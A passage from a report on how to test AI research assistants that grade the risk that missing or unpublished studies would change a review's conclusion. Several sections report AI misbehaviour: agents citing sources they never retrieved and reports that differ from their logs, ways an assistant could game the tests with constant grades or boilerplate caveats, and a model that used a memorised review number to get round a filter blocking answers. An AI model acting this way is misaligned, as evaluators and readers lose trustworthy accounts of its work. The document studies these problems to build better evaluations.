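The C index was between 0.56 and 0.58, barely better than guessing, and the grades failed eight of nine calibration tests. In a later analysis, Gartlehner and colleagues chose the expected rates closest to the observed ones, and calibration became satisfactory on two of the three definitions of stability. Taking rates from the reviews being scored can therefore make the grades look better calibrated than they are.

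These results suggest that changes in an estimate are hard to predict, but they don't rule out a useful missing-evidence grade. The reviewers graded the overall strength of the evidence, and the researchers hid studies by date, not by result. Every document also came from a body of evidence that eventually earned a high rating. Evidence seldom earns that rating when studies keep contradicting each other, so the sample probably made low grades look too pessimistic.

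The main flaw in testing assistants by hiding studies is that evaluators invent the rule for which studies to hide. An assistant could learn to detect that rule and still fail to detect what companies and universities withhold. The full review may also lack unpublished studies, which would make the reference standard wrong.

### Matched pairs

A test should not reward an assistant for warning about everything. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in testing AI agents that carry out tasks such as making payments. It contains 300 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same request, but the action is allowed in only one, for example because the payment limit is different. The researchers removed relevant facts, such as the limit, from what the agent's tools returned, and in some runs supplied an audit tool that could recover them.

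On one of the benchmark's measures, an agent succeeds on a pair only if it recovers the facts, refuses the prohibited action and completes the permitted one, so an agent that refuses everything scores zero. All ten models carried out prohibited actions on fewer tasks when they had the audit tool, but they differed in whether they used it and acted correctly on what they learned.

This benchmark doesn't involve research literature, but its design would transfer well. Take the invented meta-analysis of about 400 participants from earlier sections. In one version, the register lists unreported trials with 200 participants in total, which would have to show harm to change the conclusion. In the other, it lists unreported trials with 1,200 participants, which would change the conclusion even if they found no effect. The assistant gets credit only if it grades the risk higher in the second version.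 The two versions must differ in something the assistant can find, such as the planned number of participants.

### Revealing regulator and register results

Evaluators can use results that investigators left out of journals, so they don't have to invent a selection rule. They give the assistant the journal articles and the register entries without results, ask for a grade, and then add the results from a regulator's files. The reference standard is the analysis that includes those results. The antidepressant files are an obvious place to start because they cover some drugs whose estimates changed greatly and others whose estimates hardly changed.

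But there are few such collections, they mostly concern drugs that regulators approved, and models may remember the best-known cases.

Trial registers could supply more obscure cases, such as the 27 trials in the Basel group's 2016 set that had register results but no journal article. Evaluators could hide those results, have the assistant grade the risk, and then reveal them. They could also repeat the test with results posted after a model's training ended. But companies post results far more often than universities do, so this test would show little about how well the assistant judges unreported university trials.

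### Comparing old reviews with their updates

Evaluators could also give the assistant an old review, ask how likely missing evidence is to change its conclusion, and compare the answer with the updated review. *Investing in updating* (French, McDonald and colleagues, 2005) compared old and updated reviews to study how reviews change over time. It started with 362 Cochrane reviews from 1998 and looked for newer versions in 2002.

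The share of conclusions that change depends heavily on the sample and on what counts as a change. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* reports changed conclusions in 8 of 52 updated reviews (15%). In Gumus's benchmark of recent Cochrane questions, the conclusion had changed for 11 of the 29 questions with a comparable earlier version (38%). A constant forecast of each sample's average rate would get a Brier score of 0.13 in the first sample and 0.24 in the second. A Brier score is therefore informative only when compared with the score of a constant forecast for the same reviews.

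Simple statistical models may be hard to beat. In *The risk of conclusion change in systematic review updates can be estimated*, Bashir, Surian and Dunn trained classification trees on pairs of old and updated reviews. *A rule-based approach for automatically extracting data from systematic reviews* (2021) describes models that use just four features, including the number of trials, the number of participants and the time between the two searches. On new reviews, the best model was 81% accurate and had an area under the curve (C index) of 0.80.

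The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks because, if only 15% of conclusions change, a program that always predicts "no change" is right 85% of the time. The model also uses the time between the two searches, which an assistant grading the original review can't know because the update hasn't started. Still, an assistant that reads registers and protocols should do better than a model that uses only four numbers, and evaluators should include such a model as a comparison.

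The biggest flaw is that updates add new trials as well as old unreported ones. A trial that began after the original review was never missing from it. Evaluators can reduce this problem by counting only studies that finished before the original search. Their sample would also be selective, because fewer than half of the Cochrane reviews published in 2010 received an update, and reviewers may be keener to update a review when they expect its conclusion to change.

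### Comparing grades with an expert panel

For questions with no recovered results, evaluators could ask specialists to apply ROB-ME and compare the assistant's grade with their joint judgement. However, that judgement may be an unreliable standard, since Kanukula's pairs of assessors often disagreed. *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence* likewise found that experienced reviewers could draw very different conclusions about the strength of the same evidence. They disagreed most about complex evidence that did not lend itself to meta-analysis.

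Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. In the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, reviewers agreed moderately well (a reliability of 0.56, where 1 is perfect), but their grades hardly predicted which estimates would stay stable.

Before relying on a panel, evaluators can test it on some meta-analyses whose missing results have since come to light. Each member would independently estimate the probability that those results changed the conclusion. If the panel's Brier score is clearly better than a constant forecast's, its opinions on other questions deserve some weight. Panels are also more useful for narrower questions, such as whether an unreported trial was eligible or whether the assistant's explanation for a missing result is reasonable.

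### Auditing the search logs

A disclosure also contains factual claims, such as "ClinicalTrials.gov, searched on 1 December 2026". Evaluators can check each claim using the log of what the assistant's software did as the reference standard. Ordinary software can do most of the checking.

Gumus used this method to check citations. The test software recorded every paper an agent retrieved and compared that list with the papers cited in the answer. In 8 of 780 attempts, the agent cited something it had never retrieved. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) tested eight models on 100 research tasks and found more problems. It counted 484 cases where an agent's report differed from its log, and 498 cases of omitted limitations. These tasks were broader than literature searches, and some of the differences may have been minor, but an assistant's own account of its work clearly needs checking.

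Evaluators can make an audit more demanding by interfering with the search. They could make the trial register unavailable in a random half of the runs and check whether the assistant reports "not assessed" in those runs. An assistant that writes "no unreported trials found" when the register was unavailable has failed, even if no such trials exist.

Evaluators can use a log to confirm that a search happened, but not that it was any good. An assistant could truthfully report searching a register with a query that was bound to miss most of the relevant trials. Evaluators therefore need to compile their own list of unreported trials for a sample of questions, by searching thoroughly and writing to investigators. They can then count how many of these trials the assistant found and how many of the trials it listed were false alarms.

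AI auditors would be cheaper but less reliable. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted faults in the work of AI research agents and asked other models to score the original and damaged versions. The best models scored the original higher in 46% of cases for faults in reasoning, 55% for faults in using tools and 48% for faults in the final report. Ties counted as failures, so these figures don't mean that the models did no better than a coin toss, but an auditor that gives both versions the same score has still missed the fault. The models tested date from May 2026 or earlier.

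The choice of AI judge can also change the results. Gumus had two models grade the same 169 answers, and they agreed on about 90% of decisions. But one penalised 43% of the answers for citing an irrelevant source, while the other penalised 1%, which changed the agents' ranking. Evaluators should use ordinary software wherever it can settle a question, and should plant errors to test any AI judge they use for the rest.

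### Measuring readers' decisions

An accurate disclosure may still not improve readers' decisions, as the experiments on evidence labels and AI warnings suggest.

Evaluators could test the disclosures by randomly assigning readers to see the same answer with no disclosure, a general caveat, a search statement or the full disclosure. Readers would then make a decision, such as whether to recommend a treatment, and could look up more evidence first. Evaluators would compare each decision with the one that the full evidence supports, according to a threshold set beforehand. Some of the conclusions must hold up once the missing results are included, because otherwise readers could score well by distrusting everything.

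The share of conclusions that change when missing evidence is added also affects the results. A reader who rejects every answer will be right half the time if half of the conclusions in the experiment change, but only 9% of the time in ordinary use if 9% change there. Evaluators should use a realistic mix or reweight the results to match one.

Even then, people in an experiment don't bear the consequences of their decisions, and they may read a disclosure more carefully than they would at work. A company could get more realistic evidence by showing the disclosure to a random half of its users for several months and recording how often they open the linked register entries, though this wouldn't measure whether their decisions improved.

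### Gaming the tests

Once developers compete on these tests, some assistants will do well without making better judgements. The simplest way is to grade every conclusion "high", which would catch all those that change, so evaluators should never report only the share of changes caught. Constant answers do poorly on other measures. A constant grade has a C index of 0.5, no better than chance, and a constant forecast of 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25 in the example, much worse than 0.16.

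An assistant could also answer "not assessed" whenever a question looks difficult. Evaluators can discourage this by scoring "not assessed" as a forecast at the average rate and reporting how often the assistant uses it. They should separately count cases where no register exists, since declining to grade is correct there.

Copied caveats are harder to catch because they can sound specific. An assistant might learn to write that "several small trials in this field remain unpublished" without having looked. Evaluators could remove the names of the treatments and ask readers to match each disclosure to its review. If the readers can't, the text probably fits any review. Evaluators could also change one fact, such as the size of an unreported trial, and see whether the calculation and the grade change appropriately.

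Evaluators should also test their scoring system with an empty disclosure and a standard caveat. When Gumus sent empty answers to an AI judge, the judge counted them as refusals to answer on 14 of 30 questions, so Gumus had to reword the rule. A scoring system that gives credit to a standard caveat also needs its rules reworded.

Memorised reviews are the most serious problem. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, built a benchmark of more than 9,000 questions from Cochrane reviews and add new reviews to it every month. When they used a filter to block access to the published answers, the scores of all eight AI systems they tested fell by 0.02 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that drop may have occurred because the filter also removed useful sources by mistake.

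Blocking is also difficult. Jung and colleagues found that one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had memorised a review's identifying number and used it to fetch the article through another database. They closed that route, but filters can't remove what a model has already memorised.

It helps to use recent reviews, as Gumus did, but many of those reviews had earlier versions. Agents that could search freely scored 0.03 to 0.15 higher on questions where an earlier version of the review had reached the same conclusion than on questions with no earlier version. We would expect this if they sometimes relied on the old answer. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for questions with and without earlier versions.

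The surest protection is to record the grades before anyone knows the results. Evaluators could pick registered trials that have finished but not reported, publish the assistant's grades with a date, and wait for the results. This might take years, and developers would have replaced the model by then, but a few hundred such forecasts would still be a valuable check on the faster tests.

### Retractions, null results and trial forecasts

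Existing proposals for testing AI research systems cover parts of this. Chauhan proposes a retraction-aware score:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations used as support)

The denominator is never less than 1. If an answer has 40 supporting citations and two of them cite retracted papers without a warning, the score is 0.95. Citing a retracted paper to discuss its retraction doesn't lower the score. Software can calculate the score from public records.

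The score has weaknesses that a measure of missing evidence should avoid. Retractions are rare, so Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly could often score about 0.998 without checking for them. The score is more informative on topics where retractions are common. Padding also raises the score, since adding 60 sound citations to the same answer would lift it from 0.95 to 0.98. An answer with no citations gets a perfect 1. The score also can't measure how well an assistant judges unpublished results.

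Chauhan also calls for benchmark collections of research with a known share of null results. Evaluators could remove null results in steps and see whether an assistant's grades rise. The TESS survey experiments could be a start, but they address many different questions, and evaluators would need sets of studies on the same question to combine the results into one conclusion.

Lee proposes testing whether language models are too optimistic about clinical trials. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov and give several models only what was known at the start, such as the drug, disease and design. The models would estimate each trial's chance of success. A follow-up experiment would repeat the test under five conditions:

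- no extra information
- related trials that succeeded
- related trials that failed
- related trials of both kinds
- both kinds, with the causes of failure classified

Lee predicts that showing a model only successful trials will make its forecasts worse, and that classified failures will help most. The researchers would also vary the number of failed trials from 10 to 200 to see how much information is enough.

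These experiments would be useful because an assistant grading the risk has to estimate what an unreported trial probably found. A model that is too optimistic about trials in general will underestimate the risk that missing results are unfavourable. But the main measure in Lee's plan, the area under the curve, can't detect this optimism because it depends only on how a model ranks the trials. Raising every forecast by ten percentage points would leave it unchanged. Lee would also look at the forecasts for trials that failed, but even a well-calibrated model would give some of those a good chance of success, so a few high forecasts wouldn't show that a model is too optimistic. Comparing the average forecast with the actual success rate would test for optimism more directly, as would the Brier score.

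The trials' results would also have to become public after the models' training ended, or the models might reproduce them from training data. Researchers would have to define success in advance, since a trial can meet its main goal and still find an effect too small to matter.

None of the 2026 benchmarks described here tests whether an assistant can predict when missing studies would change a conclusion. MedEvidence comes closest among the older benchmarks, but recognising that data are missing is easier than judging what they would show.

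### Studies that never come to light

Panel opinions and log audits don't reveal what missing studies showed, and all the other tests depend on evidence that somebody eventually found. The Basel group's 2016 set included 18 trials that had neither a register entry nor an article. Most evaluators would not know about trials like these, so they would treat a conclusion as stable even if such trials could have changed it.

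The true rates could therefore be higher than the measured ones. In the example of 100 reviews, four of the 50 conclusions graded "low" changed when missing results were recovered. If studies that nobody ever finds would have changed five more, the true rate would be 18% instead of 8%, and "low" would be the wrong grade. The measured rate could also be too high, because a study that nobody finds might reverse a change that the recovered results seemed to justify.

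Evaluators can reduce this blind spot by starting from ethics committees' or funders' files and asking investigators for unpublished results. Some investigators will not reply, and some will have lost the data. Developers should therefore describe a calibrated grade as the risk from the kinds of missing evidence they could recover, and list those kinds.
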